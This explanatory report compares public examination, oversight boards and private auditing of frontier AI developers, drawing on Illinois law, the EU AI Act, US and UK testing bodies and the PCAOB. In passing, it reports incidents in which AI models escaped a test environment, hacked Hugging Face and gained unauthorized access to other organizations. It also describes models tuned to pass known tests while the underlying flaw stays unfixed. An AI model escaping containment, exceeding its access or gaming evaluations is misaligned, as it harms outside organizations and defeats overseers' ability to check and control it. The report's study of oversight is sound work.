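# Public auditors and oversight boards for AI as alternatives to a private audit market

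## What it means to audit AI publicly or privately

In an AI audit, someone outside the team responsible for an AI system checks the developer's practices, security or models against stated criteria and reaches a judgement, much as outside accountants check company books. Audits have entered AI policy because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, keep much of what matters about those models confidential. Most laws and proposals that call for AI audits let the developer hire a private firm to do them. Alternatively, government employees could test the models themselves, a public board could register and inspect the private auditors, a regulator could choose the reviewer and receive the report, or an auditor could answer to the legislature.

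### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation is narrower than an audit because it only tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and record that it solves seventy. An auditor might then use that score to check whether the model crosses the danger threshold in the company's own safety policy, and whether anyone at the company acted on the result.

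Not all writers distinguish auditing from related terms such as testing and evaluation. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory testing and monitoring as auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organization that runs it. It treats verification separately, as a check on whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

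Stein and colleagues break an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. One example of a method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developing it means choosing or building tasks that fit the purpose, which for biological weapons requires biologists as well as programmers. Collecting the evidence means running the model through the tasks, often after much engineering to make the test software work with the model. Judging the evidence means deciding what the scores show, whether to run more tests and what the developer should fix.

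Different organizations can carry out different steps of an AI audit. A government laboratory could write a hacking test, the developer's engineers could run it, and a regulator could decide what the result means. Choosing between public and private is therefore seldom a single decision. Stein and colleagues would give public bodies more of the work as the risks become more serious and the information more sensitive.

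Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit mostly involves reading documents and asking how the company identifies risks, sets limits, assigns responsibility, and responds to emergencies. A security audit covers the digital and physical defenses around the company's software and data, including the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. A model audit examines the model's behavior, using methods such as multiple-choice benchmarks, deliberate attempts to trick it, and studies of its effects on users. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by only one of these audits. A released model can pass its tests while company staff use a more dangerous one that no outsider has seen.

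How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the AI system. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what each level makes possible.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to whatever the auditor types in | Run standard tests; try to trick the model by hand or with automated attacks that need only its answers |
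| Gray-box | Some inside information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Use that information to search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights and the activity inside the model | Mount stronger attacks, study internal mechanisms, and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities |

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is access to the documents, source code, training data and internal test results related to a model. An auditor can have plenty of this and little access to the model itself, or the reverse.

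Researchers disagree somewhat about the minimum access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because querying a system yields concrete evidence about that particular system. Casper and colleagues think this is far too little for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Both positions can be right, since a rigorous audit may require more than the minimum. Most outside evaluations were still black-box in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

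Developers have a fair reason to be cautious about giving auditors access to a model's weights, because anyone who can copy the weights can take the model. Casper and colleagues describe one compromise, an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model but not copy its weights.

### Who selects, who pays, who reads, who acts

AI audit arrangements differ in who selects the auditor, who pays, who reads the full report, and who can act on it. These differences distinguish the arrangements better than the label "public" or "private" does.

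Who selects an auditor affects the auditor's incentives. Stein and colleagues point out that an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, whereas one whose contract depends on a public body has a reason to be thorough. They call this picture idealized and note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting work.

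Payment is separate from selection, since a company can pay for an auditor it did not choose. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want a profession of private AI auditors, call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

An audit report may contain trade secrets or usable instructions for defeating a safeguard, so few people argue for publishing everything. It is harder to decide who outside the company should get the unredacted version. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the company's board and executives and "in some cases" to regulators.

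Someone must also have the power to act on the findings, such as by imposing a fine, ordering a fix or halting a release. A public body does not necessarily have this power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to change anything.

### The private default in Illinois

Illinois has the clearest example of the private arrangement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party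 safety audits of AI models* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed.

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

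*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act. But the Act's text refers only to compliance with the requirements of "this Section", which deals with the framework, the reports that accompany new models and the truth of the developer's safety statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

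In the terms above, this is mainly a governance audit that also covers some security. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. It lists the topics a framework must address, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds and so writes much of the standard the auditor will judge it against.

Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, and must disclose conflicts of interest in the report.

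The audit provisions let a developer choose its auditor without approval from a state body and keep the same one indefinitely. They also set no cooling-off period before staff can move between the auditor and the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods, along with standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

Auditors get broader access, since the developer must show them all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It is unclear whether "materials" includes white-box access to a model, and an auditor checking compliance might struggle to show that such access was necessary.

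The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

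DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that state officials have no explicit right to read that full report. The provision that lets them request the report covers only the redacted version. However, another provision exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected that the state might come to hold some, perhaps because a developer volunteers one or the Attorney General obtains one in a lawsuit.

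Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, though it could serve as evidence. The developer selects and pays the auditor and controls who reads the full report, and the Attorney General starts from a copy that the developer has edited.

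Auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool, since accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. The Illinois model may spread. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer can satisfy the Act by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires third-party audits. The draft Great American AI Act in Congress would require third-party audits by federally licensed auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also points to California measures on auditor standards and a state register.

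### Models from other fields

People who want different answers to the four questions mostly borrow them from older institutions.

Bank supervisors, such as the examiners of the US Federal Reserve, are public employees who themselves go through a bank's records and question its managers. Their agency can order the bank to change its conduct.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Private accounting firms still audit listed companies, but the board sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, oversees the board.

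Regulator-appointed reviewers are private experts whom a regulator chooses or approves to examine a particular company, usually at that company's expense. British financial regulators call them "skilled persons" and receive their reports.

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office. These institutions report to the legislature and mostly examine government bodies and public spending, not private firms.

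### A model that can hack

A hypothetical case makes these arrangements easier to compare. A frontier developer is about to release a model that its own tests show can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them. The company has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, put filters in front of it and set up monitoring of customer accounts. It says these safeguards are adequate, so it plans to go ahead.

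To check that statement, an outsider would need to know how capable the model is without its safeguards and how much effort it takes to get around them. An auditor with an ordinary customer's access could attack the safeguards, but couldn't tell what the model was able to do when it refused. Brundage and colleagues therefore include versions of a model with minimal safeguards in what a developer may give an auditor. The auditor would also want the company's internal test results and some account of who decided that "adequate" was the right word.

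Suppose the release takes place in 2028 and only the Illinois Act applies. By the time of the release, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not need an audit first, because the audit is annual and is not tied to releases.

The definition of catastrophic risk may narrow the scope further. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal steers the model step by step could fall outside the definition, however large the damage. If the next yearly audit showed that the developer had broken its own framework, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation, but customers might have had the model for months by then.

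## The case for government examining AI itself

An AI model capable of hacking could harm mostly people outside the company that built it, such as those who run hospitals, banks and water systems. They have no say in whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, and neither the developer nor the audit firm it hires would pay for most of the damage. Supporters of government examination therefore argue that someone who works for the public should examine the model, preferably before its release.

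Supporters also point out that governments already have staff with security clearances to handle dangerous test results, such as a list of working ways around a model's safeguards. No one has settled on the right tests, so an auditor has to rely heavily on judgment, and one who wants to keep the client has plenty of room to be lenient.

Stein and colleagues turned this argument into a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor.

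### From the risk to the auditor

The procedure begins with what Stein and colleagues call criticality. An audit is critical if experts are unsure what could go wrong, if the harm would fall on outsiders, if checking the developer's claims is expensive, or if the audit turns up sensitive information. A serious test of a model's hacking ability has all of these features, while checking that a company has written an emergency plan has almost none.

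When criticality is high, independence matters more than cost, so the auditor should be a public body or an expert it appoints. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standard.

The next step is to compare efficiency by asking who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. Private firms have an advantage when many audits are needed, because a public body cannot easily examine thousands of products a year. Frontier AI may need fewer audits, because training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies do it. A government might manage to examine each of their models.

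The last step is to match the audit to an auditor. Public bodies can get clearances and legal rights of access, and they face public scrutiny, but they are slow to expand. Private specialists appointed by a public body have deeper expertise in their own fields. Auditors chosen by the company are the most flexible but have the most reason to be lenient. The company's own staff know the product best but are not independent.

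### Nine industries

Stein and colleagues drew this procedure from nine existing audit systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They rated each system's conditions as low, medium or high, using rough stand-ins for those that are hard to measure. They judged the cost of verification by how invasive the checks are, and sensitivity by how strictly the rules restrict the documents. The table gives their ratings for the four parts of criticality, with their provisional ratings for AI in the last row.

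| Subject of the audit | Uncertainty of risk | Harm to outsiders | Cost of verification | Sensitivity of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Medical software | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Low | High | Low | High |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | Low | Medium | Low | High |
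| Large online platforms (EU) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Risk ratings of securities | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Radio-frequency devices | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Advanced AI | Medium or high | Low or high | Medium or high | Low or high |

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, public inspectors and the plants' own staff collect the evidence and a public body judges it. The case for public examination of nuclear plants is that an accident could be catastrophic, the documents examined could help an attacker, and there are few operators to inspect.

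Radio-frequency devices are at the other end. There are far too many kinds for a public body to examine each one, and a bad one does little harm. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Private firms also do most of the auditing of company accounts, because there are many companies and an accountant can check their books without anything like a test flight.

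The ratings are open to question. Radio devices score high on sensitivity because of export-control rules, yet private firms audit them, so sensitive information does not by itself lead to government audits. Company accounts score low on harm to outsiders because the national risk register that Stein and colleagues consulted lists no accounting disaster. That score may be too low, since people lost their pensions when Enron collapsed.

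Stein and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that they observed who audits in each industry but did not measure how well the audits work. They assumed, following earlier theory, that an audit system works when the auditor suits the conditions. They also acknowledge that politics and history shape these systems, so an agency may do the auditing because it already had the experts. The nine cases include respectable precedents for government examination in aviation and nuclear power, but they don't show that public examiners catch more problems than private ones would.

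The conclusion for AI also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues averaged their ratings of criticality and other conditions on a scale from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and company accounts scored 1.43, while advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks the true figure for AI is close to 1.7 can accept all three steps and still prefer private auditors.

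Events since 2024 have made the bottom of that range harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the kind of outsider that the first step is meant to protect. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

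### Which AI audits would go to public bodies

Stein and colleagues want the government to audit selectively, with public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, that need gray-box or white-box access, and that expose sensitive information. They suggest that a team for such a test could combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the AI company.

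Private firms would do most governance and security audits, along with simple benchmark tests. Other industries have long experience with such audits, most of which reveal little information that could hurt the public. The government would accredit the auditors and set quality standards, with consequences for firms that fall short.

Under this scheme, private auditors could still conduct the annual audit in Illinois, although the state would have to start vetting them. Illinois lacks the scheme's other half, a public examiner with deep access to the model.

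Direct government examination might suit AI now, while the methods are immature, and matter less later. Stein and colleagues point out that the private organizations that learn the most about a risk do not always share it, citing oil companies' research on climate change. A public body that does its own testing learns first-hand and can turn what it learns into standards. They write that in aviation and medical products, this kind of learning eventually allowed private auditors to take over some of the work.

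### How bank examiners work

Bank supervision shows in more detail what government examiners do day to day. At the largest US banks, a dedicated team reviews records and questions managers year-round. Smaller banks usually get a full examination every 12 to 18 months.

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. The bank's directors and managers see the rating, but the bank is not allowed to publish it. Secrecy makes it easier for managers to be frank and avoids starting a run on a weak bank. It also means depositors and investors have to trust the examiners.

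If examiners find a problem, they usually begin by telling the bank to fix it. If the bank does not, the agency can issue a legally binding order, impose fines or remove managers. Most problems never get that far, partly because both sides know the agency has these powers.

Agencies that work this way are staffed differently from those that mainly bring lawsuits. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures showing that monitors make up 93% of all monitors and lawyers at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, and 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. On this measure, the Illinois arrangement is closer to the Federal Trade Commission, since its only enforcer is the state attorney general.

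Continuing access would carry over well to AI. An annual auditor could miss a dangerous model that company staff were using before its release, but an examiner who was there all year could ask about it the week it appeared. Confidential reports would carry over too, because the examiner could read everything without any of it becoming public, and nobody would have to work from a copy the developer had redacted.

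The ratings that bank examiners give would be harder to copy for AI. Examiners can compare thousands of banks using standard accounts, and they have a long record of bank failures to learn from. There are only a few frontier developers, and no catastrophe on record shows which warning signs matter. A rating of 2 for an AI company's "control of catastrophic risk" would rest mostly on the examiner's opinion.

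Examination also has critics within banking. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) argues that on-site examinations look backward and take a lot of effort. It cites reviews of the 2023 US bank failures, which found that supervisors had been active but had not dealt with the risks that sank the banks. An examination's findings could go out of date even faster in AI, where a developer may train several new versions of a model in a year.

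### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Governments already test AI on a smaller scale, and in Britain and the United States this depends on the developer's consent. UK AISI gets access to a model before release because the company agrees to provide access.

In the testing that Stein and colleagues describe, experts in fields such as biology or nuclear weapons spend long periods probing a model for one specific dangerous ability, rather than just giving it a set of exam questions. Engineers may also give the model software tools to work through a task in many steps, so that testers can see the most it can do. To test hacking, for example, they might let it run commands on a practice network and watch how far it gets.

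Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI found multiple vulnerabilities listed in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. The documents list none found by CAISI. The article also says that UK AISI works closely with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and has more influence across government than its lack of legal powers would suggest.

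This is good evidence that a public body can find flaws in leading models that their developers consider worth reporting, but weaker evidence that the testing made the models safer. Developers decide what goes into their own documents, and a list of vulnerabilities does not by itself show whether they fixed them before release.

CAISI has a similar job in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasks it with making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also tests foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and made agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI.

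CAISI can draw on the rest of the government for expertise. It chairs a task force whose original members included the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the group included participants from more than ten agencies, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. A private firm would struggle to assemble that expertise, especially on nuclear weapons, where judging whether a model's answer is dangerous may require secrets that only the government holds.

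Outsiders cannot easily tell what the 40 evaluations achieved. As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to act on CAISI's findings. In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

The White House has since added another voluntary program. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had finalized the details of tests for hacking ability in the most advanced US models. An official would not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the framework was still unpublished. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which scores count as worrying or whether such a score would prompt any action.

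### The European power to demand access

The European Union can examine general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had this power under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the Union as a whole, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

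Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a conversation. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

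The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the examiners do. Otherwise the developer could read the examiners' test questions and train the model to pass those particular tests. In a voluntary test, the examiners have to negotiate for that protection.

In urgent cases the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that the full enforcement powers start only in August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025.

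So far the AI Office has used the gentler of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" until then. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm had to answer additional questions about how they manage that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests also covered copyright.

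The AI Office then faced a harder case with the Hugging Face attack and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to press reports summarized in The Next Web's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

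None of this is an Article 92 evaluation, and the AI Office does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026. But the order of events fits the law's design, under which the office first asks for information and can then examine the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The two investigations could become the first real test of whether the office will examine a model.

The AI Office is also considering something closer to resident bank examiners. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on November 27, invites proposals on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. A workshop in January 2027 will cover how long they should stay, who should grade them and what the developer may redact. The evaluators would be independent experts, not necessarily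 public employees, so the idea could support private auditing as easily as public examination.

### Bills to make federal testing compulsory

Some members of Congress want compulsory testing in the United States too. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, require developers of the most advanced models to take part, and bar them from deploying a model if they refused. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when the White House settled on voluntary tests instead.

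CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers think this mission may conflict with safety and have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere. The Energy Department is one candidate because it has national security resources and an existing supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

Other bills would strengthen CAISI without making its tests compulsory. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would write CAISI's existing role into law and order a study of whether it needs more authority. The draft Great American AI Act would require private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and have CAISI license them, so the government would mostly oversee examinations done by others. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow the auditors'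 recommendations.

### Whether voluntary testing counts as an audit

Critics of the British and American arrangements can fairly object that a test is not an audit if the company is allowed to refuse it, and the least careful companies are the most likely to refuse. A developer that sets the terms of access can also withhold the version of the model that matters most, or allow too little time to test it properly.

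Voluntary access may weaken the independence that makes public examiners attractive. A public tester who needs a company's permission to see its next model has some reason to please the company, as a private auditor does.

Supporters of government examination can concede most of this. UK AISI and CAISI conduct evaluations, which supply evidence for an audit that someone else would have to complete. But the objection is that these bodies lack legal power, and legislation can fix that. Bank examiners do not need a bank's permission, and the AI Office has not needed a developer's permission since August. Stein and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators consider requiring audits by law and tying the results to enforcement.

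Voluntary testing is still useful before a law gives government the right to inspect models, because testers learn how to examine frontier models by doing it. A government that waited for the law would start with little idea how to inspect them. But it would be a mistake to treat an agreement to test a model as a judgment that the model is safe.

### The hacking model under a government examiner

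Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which says its safeguards are adequate, offers UK AISI its hacking model a month before release, along with a second version that has minimal safeguards. Testers could use the second version to find out how good the model is at hacking, then attack the fully safeguarded version and record how long it takes to get the same help.

If the testers got past the safeguards in an afternoon, though, they could only tell the company and warn colleagues elsewhere in government. The company could fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead with it.

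The AI Office would have more power if the developer planned to sell the model in Europe. It could demand both versions and the weights, and have the company's logging switched off. If the results pointed to a breach of the Act and an urgent danger, the Commission could block the release. But Article 92 does not require every new model to be examined before release, so the office would have to know about this one early enough to consult the AI Board, demand access and run the tests. If it first heard of the model on launch day, customers, and perhaps criminals, would already be using the model during the examination.

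An examiner with a bank supervisor's powers would probably have found out much sooner. Working on site at the company, the examiner could have read the internal test results as they came in and asked who had decided the safeguards were adequate, and why. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would address timing differently, by barring deployment if the developer refused to take part in the federal tests.

Even with full access and enough time, the examiner would still have to decide what "adequate" means. If a skilled team needs three weeks to get around the safeguards, those safeguards might stop a lone criminal but not a foreign intelligence service. Aviation inspectors can check an aircraft against detailed airworthiness rules, but examiners of a model that can hack would probably have to help write the rules they apply.

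## The case for a statutory board over private AI auditors

To examine AI companies directly, a government must hire people who understand frontier models about as well as the companies do. An oversight board would leave most of the examining to private auditors. It would decide who may audit, write the rules and check a sample of the results, so a small public staff could influence many audits. Supporters also hope that an auditor who answers to a board will worry less about displeasing a client.

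Advocates of a statutory board usually point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created in 2002. Before then, the US accounting profession largely policed itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of independent directors. The Act left that conflict of interest in place but put the auditors under the board's supervision.

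### How the PCAOB supervises accountants

The SEC appoints the board's five members, who work full-time. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, which prevents the profession from holding a majority.

A firm must register with the board before it audits a listed company. Its application lists its clients and the fees each one pays for auditing and for other services. It also describes the firm's quality controls and any legal or disciplinary proceedings against it. The firm must agree to provide documents and testimony when the board asks, and can lose its registration if it refuses.

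The board writes standards for auditing, ethics and quality control, which take effect only if the SEC approves them. The Act requires some of the content, including rules that auditors keep their working papers for seven years and that a second partner review each audit. The board started with the profession's existing standards, which it adopted in 2003 and then began replacing.

Inspectors examine a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say. Within each audit, they concentrate on the areas where mistakes are most likely, such as how the company counted its revenue.

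Inspectors check an audit without redoing it. They read the working papers, question the people who did the work, and assess whether the evidence in the file supports the auditor's signed opinion. Auditors have to close the file soon after signing, which makes it hard to fill gaps once an inspection begins. If something seems to be missing, the inspectors describe the problem to the firm in writing and consider its answer.

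In the most serious kind of deficiency, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be right, even if the auditor never checked the inventory, for example. But the audit firm may have to do the missing work, and if that uncovers an error, the company may have to correct its accounts.

The board publishes a report on each inspection, which describes the deficient audits without naming the companies. It publishes criticisms of the firm's quality controls only if the firm has not fixed the problems within 12 months. The working papers and the inspectors' records remain confidential, although the board can share them with the SEC and certain other authorities.

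The board can punish a firm only after a separate investigation, in which it can demand documents and testimony. It can then censure the firm, order training, restrict the firm's activities, fine it, or suspend or revoke its registration. The Act originally capped fines on firms at $2 million, or $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, and the caps have since risen with inflation. The board can suspend or revoke a registration only for that more serious conduct or for a refusal to cooperate. The SEC hears appeals and can reduce, cancel or increase a penalty.

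Listed companies provide most of the funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through an annual levy based on their stock-market value. The SEC approves the budget, which was about $400 million in 2025, so the board does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Fines pay for accounting scholarships, so the board has no financial reason to impose more of them. The board has survived attempts in Congress to abolish it, and several studies link its inspections to better audits.

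### Two early proposals for AI

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an audit oversight board for AI. The paper focused mostly on auditors who have no contract with the company they audit, such as academics or journalists investigating whether a hiring tool discriminates. Companies can refuse these outsiders access or threaten to sue them. If a board vetted auditors, a company would find it harder to object that it doesn't know who they are. The paper also called for a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would help auditors decide where to look.

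In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argued that simply writing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would conflict, go out of date and be easy to ignore. They wanted a permanent body to develop audit methods and keep revising them as AI changes. They also wanted audits to cover the whole development process, not only the finished model.

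Raji and colleagues' board would largely decide who may audit AI, while Manheim and colleagues' board would decide how to audit it. The PCAOB combines both functions for public company audits and adds regular inspections.

### Licensing under the Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that includes a detailed licensing scheme. Section 112 would have CAISI license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

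The audit requirement would apply to developers above the Illinois Act's large-developer thresholds of 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.

To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would check that developers had fixed problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. CAISI would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

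The IVO would check whether the developer was obeying the law and following its own safety framework, as an Illinois auditor does. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is an unusual question for an auditor, since an accountant auditing a company does not have to decide whether its products are worth having.

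Developers would have to give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

The IVO would send its report directly to CAISI's director, with a signed statement that the report was accurate and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would send CAISI a report on its response, along with the IVO's opinion on whether that response was adequate. If the IVO later learned something that invalidated its findings, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The director could also order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident.

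CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's license for any of several reasons:

- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work.
- It lost its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It failed to meet its obligations under the section.
- Models it had verified did not have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.
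- CAISI found in some other way that it could not do the job.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. CAISI could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers, up to the cost of running the scheme, and could pay some of its experts more than ordinary federal salaries.

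State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVOs' reports. They could then sue developers that skipped an audit, withheld access or misled CAISI, with penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation. The US Attorney General could also sue, and a federal lawsuit would generally block or pause a state one over the same violations. Trahan's office argues that having several enforcers prevents the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

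Licensed IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. Someone suing for death or serious injury would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and nobody could sue for property damage alone. The main penalty for a careless IVO would therefore be losing its license. The probable reason for the immunity is that a small audit firm could not survive, or perhaps insure against, claims for a billion-dollar disaster. US accountants have no comparable immunity, and investors do sue them over bad audits.

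### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass, partly because some in the industry also opposed it.

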